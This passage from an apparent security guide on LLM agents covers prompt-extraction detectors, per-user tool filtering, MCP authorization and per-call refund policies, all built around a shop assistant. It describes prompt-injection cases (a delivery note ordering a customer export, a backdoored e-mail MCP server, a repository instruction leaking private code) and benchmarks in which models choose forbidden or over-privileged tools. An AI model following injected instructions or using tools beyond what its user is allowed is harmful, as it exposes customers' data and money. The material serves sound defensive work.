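Nayan and colleagues mixed queries from four attack methods into five collections of normal queries, with one attack query for every nine normal ones. AdvGuard caught between 91% and 100% of the attack queries. It wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of normal queries, and less than 1% in most tests. PromptGuard, an existing detector that judges messages one at a time, caught only about 35% of LeakAgent's queries. When LeakAgent and another automated attacker, PLeak, could respond to AdvGuard's refusals, the rate of exact copies of the prompt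 still fell from 73–95% to at most 1%.

AdvGuard needs only the user's messages, so it works with a hosted model. It took 33 milliseconds per message on average, which a customer would not notice, and no more than 99 milliseconds for 99% of messages.

AdvGuard's second and third stages begin only when a group contains at least 30 messages. An attacker who needs fewer is checked only by the risk score, and many extraction attacks are much shorter. JustAsk, for example, had only 15 attempts on each deployed assistant. The risk score caught at least 95% of attack queries from five collections in one test, but only 69% in another that used long conversations. AdvGuard's strongest results therefore apply more to long campaigns than to a user who makes a few good attempts.

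AdvGuard also does not cover attackers who use several accounts. It examines each session separately, so it never links messages from ten people sharing the work or from one person using ten accounts. It does not check instructions hidden in retrieved documents or tool results. It can clear its records regularly, such as every 24 hours, which helps a patient attacker. All the test messages were in English.

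AdvGuard's false-positive rate differed between tests. In the main test, on three collections of conversations, it flagged between 1.3% and 3.4% of normal messages. In a later test of its separate stages, the complete system flagged none in two of those collections. The higher range is safer to use for planning.

### Why most alarms can be false

A false-positive rate of 3.4% sounds low, but its effect depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose the shop's assistant receives 100,000 normal queries and 100 attack queries in a month, and the detector catches every attack. It also flags 3.4% of the normal queries, or 3,400. Of the 3,500 alarms, only 100 are attacks, which is under 3%. In general:

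share of alarms that are attacks = rA / (rA + fN)

where A is the number of attack queries, N the number of normal ones, r the share of attacks the detector catches and f the false-positive rate.

Nayan and colleagues used a mix of one attack for every nine normal queries. With that mix and the same error rates, 77% of the alarms would be attacks. Researchers need plenty of attacks to measure a detector, but results from such a mix make it look far more precise than it would be in a shop. In the example, a false-positive rate of 1% would still produce 1,000 false alarms, or 91% of all alarms. The rate would have to fall to 0.1% before half of the alarms were attacks.

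The shop would be foolish to refuse 3,400 legitimate queries a month to protect its instructions on tone. After an alarm, it could instead limit how fast that customer can send messages, for example, or record the conversation for staff to review if the alarms continue. A false alarm then barely inconveniences the customer. Blocking makes more sense for a service with few users and a valuable prompt, where staff can quickly restore access after a mistake.

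### Choosing a defence

The choice of defence depends on the developer's access to the model, the value of the text and how many bad answers or refusals users will accept. Combining defences helps most when they fail in different ways. For example, an overlap filter catches exact copies that get past an instruction, while a shield found by PSM also reduces translated leaks. Adding a second nondisclosure sentence probably helps much less.

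The shop rents its model through an API, and its remaining private text is worth little. A plain instruction not to reveal that text is enough, perhaps with a filter for the private sentences. The last row of the table applies regardless of what access the developer has.

| Access to the model | Value of the private text | Tolerance for refusals or worse answers | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
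| API only | Low | Low | A plain instruction and a model that resists extraction in the developer's own tests |
| API only | High | Low | A PSM shield, a filter limited to private sentences, and session monitoring that records or slows suspicious use |
| API only | High | High | The same measures, with AdvGuard or a similar detector allowed to block |
| Weights and control of the model's input | High | Low | AREA, with new training after each prompt change |
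| Full control of the model | High | High | Prompt obfuscation or SysVec, if the prompt is simple and the assistant passes tests of its normal work |
| Any | Harmful if even one person reads it | Any | Keep the text out of the prompt |

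## Deciding which tools the model sees for each user

Tool definitions are as exposed as the system prompt, because the model can repeat either. When someone connects an MCP server, the application automatically adds the server's tool names and descriptions to the model's prompt, as Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025) explain in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. Developers should therefore assume that users can read every definition the model receives.

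A tool's definition can reveal a lot. From the name export_customers, a customer can learn that the shop can produce its whole customer list as a file. If the tool has a parameter for including phone numbers, the customer learns that the shop stores them. If the description includes a rule that staff should run the export only after a manager approves it in the staff portal, a fraudster learns whom to impersonate. A connected third-party tool can also receive parts of the context through the arguments the model sends it, as Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*.

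The shop can make a tool's definition reveal less by leaving out anything the model doesn't need, such as database names and approval details. But the model needs some description of a tool to use it, so when a user isn't allowed to use the tool, leaving out the whole definition protects it better.

### Building a catalogue for each user

The host application can choose the definitions separately for each request:

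1. It authenticates the user and reads their role from the session on the server.
2. It looks up the role's entitlements, the list of tools that people in that role may use.
3. It builds a catalogue from the definitions of those tools and the directions for using them.
4. It sends the model this catalogue and no other definitions.
5. When the model returns a tool call, it looks up the entitlements again and refuses the call if the tool is not among them.

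In the shop, the model sees find_order, issue_refund and search_help when it serves customers. For staff, it also sees export_customers. The system prompt for customers has to leave out the instructions for export_customers, because hiding a tool's definition achieves little if the prompt still explains how to use it.

The fifth step is necessary because a model can call a tool it was never offered. A customer may have read about export_customers on a forum and typed the name into the chat, or the model may guess a plausible name. If the host application runs any function whose name it recognizes, as OpenAI's sample code does, it will export the customer list even though the definition was hidden. The second lookup prevents this. It also blocks the call when an employee loses access mid-conversation, after the model has seen the definition.

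The refusal should be the same as for a tool that doesn't exist. If the host application replied that customers may not use export_customers, it would confirm to a user guessing tool names that the tool exists. The shop should also start a new conversation when the user's role changes, since earlier messages may contain tool results that the new role isn't allowed to see.

This catalogue controls only access to the tool as a whole, so the server still has to check the arguments and the order in each call.

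### An enterprise gateway

A company with many AI agents can filter tools in one place. *Applying Anthropic Primitives at Large Enterprises* (Salapa, 2026) describes doing this with a gateway, a server between a company's agents and its other systems. A text file states which directory groups, the company's existing lists of who belongs to which team, may use each tool. Administrators edit the file, and version control records every change.

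When an agent requests its catalogue, the gateway looks up the caller's groups and returns only the tools that at least one of those groups can use. For any other tool, the gateway returns a 404 (not found) if the agent requests its description and a 403 (forbidden) if the agent tries to call it. In Salapa's sample code, the gateway checks each call by rebuilding the caller's catalogue and looking for the tool in it. Any name outside the catalogue gets the same 403, so calling a guessed name doesn't reveal whether the tool exists.

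The agent fetches the catalogue once per run and keeps it for a short time, so the model may still see a tool after the user has lost access, but the gateway will refuse the call. An application that serves many users must store each catalogue under the correct user's identity, or one user could receive another's.

The caller can be an engineer at a terminal, a scheduled job with its own identity, or an employee using a chat assistant. In the last case, the gateway uses the employee's identity rather than the assistant's, which keeps the assistant from becoming a confused deputy.

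The gateway's tools are very broad, though. Each connected system, such as a document store or a database, has one general tool through which the model can send any request it composes. The catalogue therefore determines which systems a caller can reach, but not what they can do there. Salapa argues that current models know the major business systems well enough to write their own requests, and that a fixed list of narrow functions only limits them. Errico and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They criticize a tool on the database company Snowflake's MCP server that accepts any database command, and recommend narrow functions that a data team has reviewed, such as one that returns the revenue for a given month.

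Which view is right depends mainly on whose permissions the connected system applies. The gateway obtains a credential tied to the caller, so a document store can still refuse to open files the employee isn't allowed to read. But the shop's customers have no accounts in its order database, so a general database tool would run with the shop's own permissions, and a customer who could use it might read everyone's orders. The shop needs narrow tools, because filtering tools by name is only useful if each one can perform only a limited set of actions.

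Salapa reports no benchmark and supports the design only with his experience with large European companies on Microsoft's Azure cloud. He warns that the gateway does nothing about agents that teams had already connected to company systems by other means.

### Telling the model which tools to avoid

It would be simpler to show every user's model all the tools and list the permitted ones in the prompt. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, tested how well this works. He collected definitions of 507 tools from services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, and labelled each by domain, such as payments, messaging or identity. He then wrote 200 tasks that tempted an agent from one domain to use another domain's tool. For example, a data-analysis agent might receive a request that required a payment tool.

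Of the 200 tasks, 50 named the forbidden action directly, 50 only implied it, 50 included a claim that the user had special authority, and 50 put the forbidden action after a harmless first step. The model saw between 71 and 182 tools, depending on the domains involved.

Uppala ran every task under three conditions. In the first, the model saw the tools from both domains and received no guidance. In the second, it saw the same tools, and the system prompt named the permitted ones and forbade all others. In the third, a proxy program between the agent and the tool servers removed the forbidden tools before the model saw the list. The table shows how often each model chose a forbidden tool.

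| Model | All tools, no guidance | All tools, with a written prohibition | Permitted tools only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The written prohibition helped Llama and Claude a great deal and Qwen only a little. The gap between Qwen and the other two is too large to be chance. With the prohibition, the 95% confidence intervals for the rate of choosing a forbidden tool are 1.8–7.7% for Llama, 7.4–16.9% for Claude and 30.5–43.9% for Qwen. Claude was most vulnerable to tasks with claims of authority, choosing a forbidden tool in 96% of them without guidance and 22% with the prohibition. Llama and Claude never chose one in the two-step tasks with the prohibition.

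The abstract overstates how often prompting fails. It gives a rate of 48–68% for models using the tools "even when explicitly instructed not to", but those figures come from the condition without instructions. When models were told not to use the tools, the rate was 4–37%, which is still far too high for a tool that exports customer data.

The rates in the last column would be zero for any model and any task, because a model cannot choose a tool that isn't on its list. The proxy also checks each call when it arrives, in case the model names a tool it hasn't seen, but the reported rates don't test this check. Uppala's experiment does measure how unreliable the prompt is, but only for one wording of the prohibition and three models that were small or no longer leading by late 2026.

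Another limitation is that Uppala required the models to call a tool every time, so they could not refuse or ask a question. If none of the permitted tools suited the task, the model had to choose between a forbidden tool and an irrelevant one. This may make the models look worse than they would be in use. He later ran a test in which the models could decline to call a tool. It included 100 requests that the permitted tools could not fulfil. With the written prohibition, Claude called no tool in 99% of these, Qwen in 35% and Llama in 13%. The requests differed from the original 200 tasks, so the two tests aren't directly comparable, but the forced choice probably explains much of Claude's 11.5%.

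Hiding some tools does not ensure that the model uses the remaining ones sensibly. In the same test, even when Llama saw only permitted tools, it called one of them in 71% of the requests that those tools could not fulfil. The shop's assistant might similarly respond to a request for the customer list by searching for an order or, much worse, issuing a refund.

The proxy returned a filtered catalogue in a median of 1.5 milliseconds, and within 4.4 milliseconds for 99% of requests, though everything ran on one machine. Its security depends on a trustworthy source of identities and correct labels. It shows an agent any tool that shares at least one label with the agent's permissions, so careless labelling can expose a tool to too many agents. If the shop labelled export_customers both "staff" and "orders", an agent with access to "orders" would see it.

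### Large catalogues and tools added later

Hand-picked lists are manageable for a shop with four tools, but the official MCP server for GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code, has many more. In 2025, Errico and colleagues reported that it offered over 90 tools, whose definitions took up more than 46,000 tokens. The tools ranged from reading proposed code changes to deleting files. Someone who gave an agent all of them when it only needed to read would also have let it delete files, and an injected instruction could have exploited that access.

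The figure of 90 is a snapshot, because GitHub has kept changing the tools. On October 29, 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that the server now switches on fewer groups of tools by default and that several tools had been merged into fewer, more powerful ones. For example, four tools for reviewing code changes became one, with a parameter that selects the action. GitHub added more tools in January 2026 and released version 1.4.0 of the server that June. Developers can find the current number by counting the definitions the server returns under their own settings.

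The number of tools is a poor measure of what an agent can do. The merged review tool, for example, can create, submit or delete a review. An allowlist of permitted tool names has to permit all three actions or none, so a developer who wants an agent to create reviews but not delete them must also check the parameter that selects the action.

According to GitHub's documentation, developers can enable whole groups of its tools, the default set or all of them, and in December 2025 GitHub added a setting for naming individual tools (GitHub, 2025). These fixed allowlists suit an agent that does the same job for everyone, but they don't distinguish between users unless the host application sends a different list for each.

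An allowlist also protects against tools that appear later. Errico and colleagues found that almost all applications that use MCP enable new tools as soon as a connected server offers them. If the server's operator adds a tool for deleting a code repository, agents can use it without anyone approving it. With an allowlist, the new tool stays unavailable until someone adds it. Errico and colleagues recommend that the gateway return a clear "tool unavailable" reply and that administrators then review the tool. They also recommend notifying the user. This helps when the user is an employee, but a shop should alert its own staff instead of naming an internal tool to a customer.

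*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) combines an allowlist of tools with a check on the server. The host application first downloads a short signed statement that identifies the server and gives the sensitivity of the data the server may handle. It verifies the signature with a key it already trusts and checks that the key's owner may vouch for that level of sensitivity. If the statement lists particular addresses, the server's address must be one of them. Even after approving a server, the host application allows calls only to the tools on its list for that server. It refuses any other call before sending anything over the network, even if the server advertises the tool.

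Metere works for Enclawed, which makes the software and evaluated it. The software refused all 27,025 different tool names that a language model generated to get past the allowlist. Any program that accepts only exact matches should do this, so the large number adds little. A test with Google's live Gmail server is more informative about practical use. The software passed on a call to a permitted tool and blocked one to an unlisted tool. But Google publishes no signed statement, so Enclawed had to approve the server through a configuration it signed itself. Until server operators adopt the format, the allowlist is the more useful half of the design.

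An allowlist of tool names doesn't detect when a permitted tool changes its behaviour. In September 2025, someone modified an unofficial MCP server for Postmark, an e-mail service, so that its send_email function secretly copied every message to an attacker. The server had about 1,500 downloads a week. The tool's name stayed the same, so an allowlist would have let the calls through. A company can avoid this by installing one reviewed version and reviewing each update before switching to it.

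### Separate agents for separate levels of access

The strongest of these methods, and the simplest to explain to an auditor, is for the shop to run separate assistants for customers and staff. The customer assistant's host application would contain no code for exporting customer records, and its account would have no permission to read the full customer table. This removes the risk, present in a shared assistant, that a mistake in the role lookup exposes export_customers.

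Running separate assistants for customers and staff also creates more work, since the shop has to update and test two prompts and two sets of tools. The protection weakens if the assistants can pass tasks to each other. A customer might get the customer assistant to ask the staff assistant for an export, and the staff assistant would receive the request from a trusted source. Uppala's proxy does not protect against delegation to an agent with broader permissions. Salapa's solution is to pass the original user's identity along with the task and limit the second agent's tools to what that user may do.

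### Showing tools by task stage and risk

Filtering tools by user identity still shows the model every tool an employee is entitled to use, even when the task doesn't need it. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarize the delivery notes on today's orders. The model has access to export_customers while it reads those notes, and a stranger may have written one of them. If that note contains an instruction to export the customer list, the filter won't block the export, because the employee is allowed to export the list even though they didn't ask to.

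The host application can reduce this risk by showing the model each tool only at the stage of a task that needs it. The shop could offer issue_refund only after find_order has returned an order that belongs to the customer and qualifies for a refund. It could offer export_customers only after an employee chooses "export" in the staff interface.

In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) generalize this idea. They describe each tool by the facts it needs before it can run, the facts it produces, and its risk. Medium- and high-risk tools also need proof of authorization. For example, the model sees send_email only when the task requires sending a message and the facts established so far include "recipient confirmed".

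The method first looks for the route to the goal with the lowest score:

score = number of steps + λ × total risk

A low-risk tool adds 0 to a route's total risk, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4. The developer sets λ to decide how many extra steps a safer route is worth. One step with a high-risk tool scores 1 + 4λ, while three low-risk steps score 3, so the method chooses the longer route once λ is above 0.5. It then shows the next tool on that route if the tool's authorization is in place. If the authorization is missing, the method shows a tool that can obtain it, such as one that asks the user to confirm. If no such tool exists, it shows no risky tool.

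Iyer and Babu compared this with simpler filters on 100 invented tools for e-mail, calendars and files. Their agent was a program that followed every injected instruction whose required tool was visible, which is the worst case for a filter.

| Tools the agent sees | Average number of medium- and high-risk tools visible | Injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 26.00 | 100% |
| The ten best keyword matches for the request | 2.66 | 100% |
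| Every tool that could run at this stage | 1.51 | 75% |
| Only the next tool needed for the goal | 0.20 | 25% |
| The next tool, if risk and authorization allow it | 0.18 | 0% |

The keyword filter removed about 90% of the risky tools but stopped none of the injections, because the tests were designed to make the dangerous tool sound relevant. Shortening the catalogue therefore doesn't necessarily make it safe. Keyword filters save tokens, but they don't check what the user is allowed to do.

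The researchers then repeated the comparison between the last two filters with seven real models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B. All seven made the dangerous call in exactly 25% of trials with the first filter and never with the second. The researchers take this uniformity as confirmation of their argument, but it is probably weak evidence about the models. The first filter shows only the next tools on the route, and the software made most models call a tool, so when the dangerous tool was visible, the model may have had nothing else to choose.

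The zero success rate depends on who can supply the proof of authorization. When the researchers let injected text set facts such as "recipient confirmed", the rate returned to 25%. Only trusted code or an actual user should be able to set such facts. The benchmark is rather lax here, since it treats reading an e-mail as proof that someone has approved its deletion. The method also doesn't prevent misuse of a tool after authorization, such as sending a confirmed recipient the wrong file. Iyer and Babu wrote all the tools, tasks and injections themselves, and have not yet tried the method on an independent benchmark.

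Risk-based gating suits tasks with a clear goal and a predictable order of steps. A support conversation often has neither, since a customer may ask about a parcel, then a refund, then a different order. The shop would have to infer the goal from the conversation, and a wrong inference would hide tools the model needs.

### The costs of a smaller catalogue

Hiding tools can stop an agent from doing legitimate work. When GitHub made its changes in October 2025, it warned users that a familiar tool might seem to be missing. An agent can't request a tool that is hidden from it, so it may respond that the task is impossible. The shop's staff would need an easy way to report such failures.

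Filtering has mixed effects on ordinary work. Uppala gave the models 140 permitted requests and compared filtering with the written prohibition. With filtering, Llama's success rate rose from 77.9% to 82.1%, perhaps because it had fewer tools to confuse, but Qwen's fell from 60.7% to 48.6%. Claude's barely changed, at 19.3% and 18.6%. Because Claude was the strongest of the three models, its low rate suggests that the scoring was strict or that it often asked for clarification. The proxy didn't refuse any permitted calls, so the differences came from how the models responded to a shorter list. Developers have to test filtering with the model they plan to use.

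Badly chosen settings can do more damage. When Iyer and Babu set λ to 0.5, their method failed half of the tasks that required authorization. It repeatedly chose a short route through a dangerous tool and then withheld that tool, so the agent could not continue. At λ = 2, it completed every task.

Showing the model fewer tools usually saves tokens. In the same benchmark, showing all 100 tools used about 22 times as much text per task as risk-based gating. However, changing the list at every step can prevent the provider from reusing cached calculations, because the tool definitions come near the start of the context.

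Every method also requires upkeep, and more precise filtering generally requires more of it.

| Method | What the developer has to maintain | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed allowlist | One list of tool names, with a review whenever a server changes | An agent that does one job for everybody |
| Catalogue by identity | Roles, groups and the tools each may use | One assistant for users with different rights |
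| Separate agents | Two or more prompts, tool sets and accounts | A few clearly different levels of access |
| Disclosure by task stage | Rules for when each tool appears | Tasks with a fixed order, such as refunds |
| Risk-based gating | Requirements, results, risk and authorization for every tool | Agents with many dangerous tools and well-defined goals |

The shop has two roles and four tools, so a catalogue by identity is enough to start with. A new tool should stay hidden until someone assigns it to a role. The shop should also add one rule that shows export_customers only when an employee asks for an export. If it later gives staff more powerful tools, such as one for changing prices, a separate staff assistant would be worth the extra work.

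## Checking permission at every tool call

Every customer's assistant needs issue_refund, so filtering the tool catalogue cannot determine which refunds a customer is allowed. Whether a refund is allowed depends on the order number and the amount, which the model supplies only when it makes the call. Code outside the model must therefore check each call just before running it. Security engineers call the place where this check happens the enforcement point.

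Agent software often does not check permission at every tool call. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common agent frameworks, reports that those it covers let developers choose which tools are available but do not, by default, check permission for each call. A developer who has set up the list of tools carefully may not notice that these per-call checks are missing.

### How the assistant becomes a confused deputy

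The shop's assistant works through a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. The account can refund any order because the assistant serves every customer, but each customer is entitled to refunds only on their own orders.

Suppose a shop lets customers choose which saved card receives a refund. The customer who placed order 1047 tells a convincing story and asks for $40 back on order 1048, which belongs to a stranger. The model returns a call to issue_refund with the number 1048. If the host application checks only whether its own account may refund that order, the money goes to the wrong person.

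The host application is a confused deputy because it used the shop's authority to act on an order number the customer supplied, without any code checking that the customer was entitled to that order, so no stolen password was needed. A model that is harder to fool would make this mistake less often, but the shop's database already records who placed order 1048, so there is no reason to leave that check to the model.

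*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues that developers should decide authorization at each tool call instead of trusting an agent broadly at the start. It separates two questions that each decision has to answer. The first is how much authority the person behind the request has passed on. The second is where the content that prompted the call came from, and whether its author had any right to prompt it.

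Checking who owns the order shows only whether the user has the authority to act on it. Employees may refund any customer's order, so an instruction hidden in a delivery note could still make an employee's assistant refund the note's author.

### A shared account or a token for each user

The shop can keep the shared service account and have the host application add the customer number from the session to every call. Alternatively, it can give the tool server a token issued for that customer. This token is a short piece of data, signed by the shop's sign-in service, that identifies the customer and specifies which server may accept it, what it permits and when it expires. The tool server verifies the signature and reads the customer number from the token.

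| | Shared service account | Short-lived token for the user |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool server can verify | The request came from the assistant | The request came from the assistant on behalf of this customer |
| What a call can reach if the shop forgets a check | Any order | Only this customer's orders, if the database also applies the token |
| What a stolen copy is good for | Every order, until the shop replaces it | One customer's orders, for a few minutes |
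| What the shop has to build | An ownership check in every tool | A service that issues tokens, and servers that verify them |

The token's main advantage is that it limits the damage from a forgotten check, but only if the system that holds the data also enforces the customer's permissions. The shop's payment service authenticates only the shop, not its customers. The tool server therefore has to request refunds with the shop's own payment key, and could still act as a confused deputy when it does. Whichever design the shop chooses, the ownership check has to come before the refund request.

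A user's own token can also be far too broad. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub with an older type of access token. The token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. Summarizing the open issues in one repository takes only two tools, both read-only. Someone reportedly exploited this excess access by placing an instruction in a public repository that led an agent to read and publish its user's private repositories.

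A token limited to reading one repository would have prevented that attack. But the user's next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires write access, and the one after that may involve a different repository. With a narrow token, the agent keeps stopping to ask for more access, so people tend to grant too much at the start.

### What the MCP specification requires

The Model Context Protocol has its own rules for tokens. The version in force in November 2026 dates from July 28 of that year. The protocol's lead maintainers set March 30, 2027, as the target for the next version (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*).

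Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. A server that offers tools over the web should follow the specification if it uses authorization. The specification builds on OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a program act for a user without learning the user's password. A server that runs on the user's own computer and exchanges text directly with the host application should instead take its credentials from its environment, such as the computer's settings.

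For a server on the web, the process goes roughly as follows:

1. The host application sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and states where to get one.
2. The host application sends the user to an authorization server, the program that issues tokens, and names the tool server it wants to use.
3. The user signs in and agrees, and the authorization server issues an access token.
4. The host application attaches the token to every request it sends to the tool server.
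5. The tool server checks that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this particular server.

The server named in a token is its audience. Suppose the shop adds an outside company's tool server for tracking parcels. If the shop's refund server accepted any token from the shop's sign-in service, the outside company could take a token that a customer had sent to the tracking server and use it to request refunds. The audience check prevents this by rejecting tokens meant for another server. Host applications must name the intended server in step 2 even if the authorization server ignores the name. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that the protection depends on the authorization server supporting it.

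The specification also forbids a tool server from passing the token it received to another service. To use that service, the tool server must obtain a separate token from the service's own authorization server. Otherwise the second service would accept a token meant for the tool server, which would defeat the audience check. The rule also limits what a careless or compromised service can do with the tokens it receives.

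Tokens carry scopes, which are named permissions such as reading files. If a call needs a scope that the token lacks, the server should refuse the call and list the missing scopes. The host application can then ask for a new token, which may require the user's consent. This process, called step-up authorization, lets an agent start with few permissions. However, the new request should include the earlier scopes too, so that the agent doesn't lose access it still needs. Permissions can therefore accumulate during a long task. Short-lived tokens, which the specification recommends mainly to limit the harm from leaks, don't prevent this if the host application keeps renewing the full set of scopes.

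A scope is also too coarse to control the shop's refunds by itself. A scope named "refunds" can permit refunds, but it doesn't specify whose order or how much. A server may work out the required scopes from a call's arguments, so the shop could define one scope for refunds up to $100 and another for larger ones. The shop's own code would still have to compare the order's owner with the customer, because a server can follow the whole specification and still refund order 1048 to the wrong person.

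The July version also removed sessions from the protocol. As Mittelstand Cafe's *MCP-Spezifikation 2026-07-28* explains, a server that needs to remember something between calls now issues its own identifier, which the client sends back as an ordinary argument in a later tool call. As with the shop's references to saved cards, the server should accept the identifier only from the user it was created for.

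Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* uses "confused deputy" for a narrower problem, which affects MCP servers that pass requests on to another company's service. Such a proxy may use one fixed identity with that service for all the applications connected to it. The service may have a record that the user already approved the proxy and not ask again, so a malicious application can get access without the user's consent. The proxy therefore has to ask the user itself about each application that registers automatically.

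Practice lags behind these rules. Mittelstand Cafe, in an article that also promotes a vendor's MCP software, reports on a May 2026 study by researchers at Fudan University. The researchers found 7,973 reachable MCP servers, of which 3,233 (41%) exposed their tools without authentication. They also examined 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one. Some of the open servers may offer only harmless public information, and the 119 may not be typical because they were the ones the researchers could test. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that servers built for earlier versions may not have kept up. Developers can tell little about what a server enforces from its MCP support alone, so they should check.

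### A policy for issue_refund

The shop's refund rule, as server code, has three conditions: the order belongs to the customer in the session, the requested amount a is positive, and the total refunded on the order stays within both $100 and the price paid. If the order does not exist or the database does not reply, the server refuses. For order 1047, which cost $60, the policy gives these results:

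| Requested refund | Already refunded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $40 on order 1047 | $0 | Allowed |
| $40 on order 1047 | $30 | Refused, because only $30 remains |
| −$40 on order 1047 | $0 | Refused, because the amount is not positive |
| $40 on order 1048 | $0 | Refused, because the order belongs to someone else |

A request that fails only because of the $100 limit goes to staff.

The tool server must also handle repeated calls. If the payment service pays a refund but its reply gets lost, the model may call issue_refund again. Both calls could satisfy the policy if the order cost enough to cover two refunds. The host application can avoid a double payment by giving each intended refund its own number and reusing it for retries, so the tool server recognizes the repeat.

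The larger gap is that the policy checks each order separately. A customer who bought ten $90 items in separate orders can claim that every one arrived broken. Each refund meets all three conditions, and together they come to $900.

The shop therefore needs a cumulative cap, like the bank's daily limit. Let T be the total that the customer has received through the assistant in the past 30 days, and add a fourth condition:

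T + a ≤ 200

The first two $90 refunds bring T to $180. The third would bring it to $270, above the $200 limit, so it goes to staff. In this example, the limit reduces the most a dishonest customer can get from the assistant in any 30 days from $900 to $200, although a patient one could collect roughly $2,400 in a year.

A cap per customer does little against someone with many accounts, or against an injected instruction that affects many customers' conversations. A thousand accounts with one $90 refund each would cost the shop $90,000. A second cap on the assistant's total refunds per day limits the loss. But an attacker could use up the daily cap on purpose, so the server should send any requests above it to staff instead of rejecting honest customers.

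Surapani and colleagues identify such bounds on the combined effect of many permitted actions as one of two main unresolved gaps in authorization for agents, the other being enforcement at run time. Refunds are easy to add up because they share a unit. It is much harder to measure the combined effect of reading a customer's address, opening a web page and sending an e-mail.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose an answer they call elastic least privilege. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow others for a limited time, paying from a budget that gradually refills. More powerful permissions cost more. In their suggested scale, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The price also rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination:

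multiplier = 1 / (1 − φ)

Here φ is the share of the forbidden combination that the session already has. One such combination is exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. The price is 1.5 times normal for a session with one of these and three times normal for a session with two. The system always refuses the third. Returning a permission doesn't lower φ, because the agent may still have the sensitive data in its context.

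The proposal is untested and describes how well it would work as an open question. Its weights also depend on judgement. For the shop's refunds, a total in dollars is simpler and more useful.

### Policies written by people and by models

The shop can write its refund policy by hand because it has one tool that pays out money and knows who may use it. A general-purpose agent may have hundreds of tools and a different task every time. Several research systems are designed to generate a suitable policy for each task.

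*Progent* (2025) describes a system that checks tool calls against policies on their arguments. Developers can write policies that apply to every task. A language model then reads the user's request and sets limits on the arguments of the relevant tools, such as allowing e-mail only to one address. After a tool returns a result, a model decides whether the limits need to change. This decision is risky because the result may contain an injected instruction. According to Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, Progent can tighten a policy automatically but needs approval to loosen it. An injected instruction could therefore obstruct the task, but it could not loosen the limits unless the approver agreed.

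MiniScope, another system, works with the scopes that existing services already define. It arranges them by which ones contain others, then uses an optimization program to find the lowest-weight set that covers the task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that sometimes neither of two scopes contains the other. For example, one scope might let an agent read every customer's orders, and another might let it read and change a single customer's orders. Either could be enough to look up one parcel, but which one grants less privilege depends on the weights assigned to reading and changing. The paper notes that MiniScope's designers do not discuss whether its optimum is unique.

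CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, is designed to establish where an instruction came from, which limiting arguments and choosing scopes do not do. One model receives only the user's request and writes a small program of tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text and extracts values from it. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and checks a policy before every call. In the shop, an employee's request to summarize delivery notes would produce a program that reads notes and writes a summary. A note asking for a refund could not add a call to issue_refund, because the model that reads the note does not write the program.

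A note could still affect the values that the program uses. If an employee asks the assistant to send a replacement to the address in the note, that address comes from a stranger, and the policy must specify whether the assistant may use it. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a related system that alerts the user when untrusted data reaches a privileged tool call. The user then decides, which works only if the user can tell a good address from a bad one.

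CapScope, the system for coding agents in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), uses a simpler protection. It sets an upper limit on permissions for the whole task before the agent sees any repository text or tool output, so injected text arrives too late to raise the limit. Other agents that help with the task can receive authority only from within that limit. The drawback is that the system has to predict what the task will require, and developers often learn that only by reading the code.

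If one of these policies is too loose, the attack succeeds and the log shows an ordinary permitted call. If it is too strict, the system refuses legitimate work. Suppose the shop's programmer forgets to include the $8 delivery charge in the price paid. The system will then reject the model's request to refund the full $68 to a customer whose parcel never arrived. This mistake is easy to find because the customer complains, whereas a policy that is too loose can stay in place for months.

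As with the detectors for extraction attempts, a figure for blocked attacks means little without the share of legitimate calls the policy also refuses. If the shop receives 5,000 legitimate refund requests a month, a policy that wrongly refuses 2% of them turns away 100 honest customers. That may be tolerable if those customers only have a short wait for a member of staff, but not if the refusal is final. The shop should record which condition caused each refusal and have someone review a sample of the refusals.

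The person responsible for the policy should know the rule and be able to change it. In the shop, the person in charge of refunds should set the amounts, and a programmer should turn them into conditions. A model can help draft a policy for a new tool, but if it also decides each customer's limits during a conversation, the customer can try to talk it into higher ones.

### Whether models choose the less powerful tool

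Policies limit what an agent may do, but several permitted tools may suit the same task, and the model chooses among them. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models tend to choose the least powerful of these tools.

ToolPrivBench is a set of 544 scenarios, each with a task and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. Any of the six can complete the task. In one scenario, the agent has to record that an employee has a new manager. It can use the normal personnel system, or it can write directly to the employee database and skip the usual checks. Two models and then human reviewers checked that the lower-privilege tools were sufficient. The researchers also made calls to those tools fail with temporary errors, such as a lost connection.

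Six of the 11 models used a more powerful tool in over 30% of the scenarios when there was a less powerful one they hadn't tried. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5.

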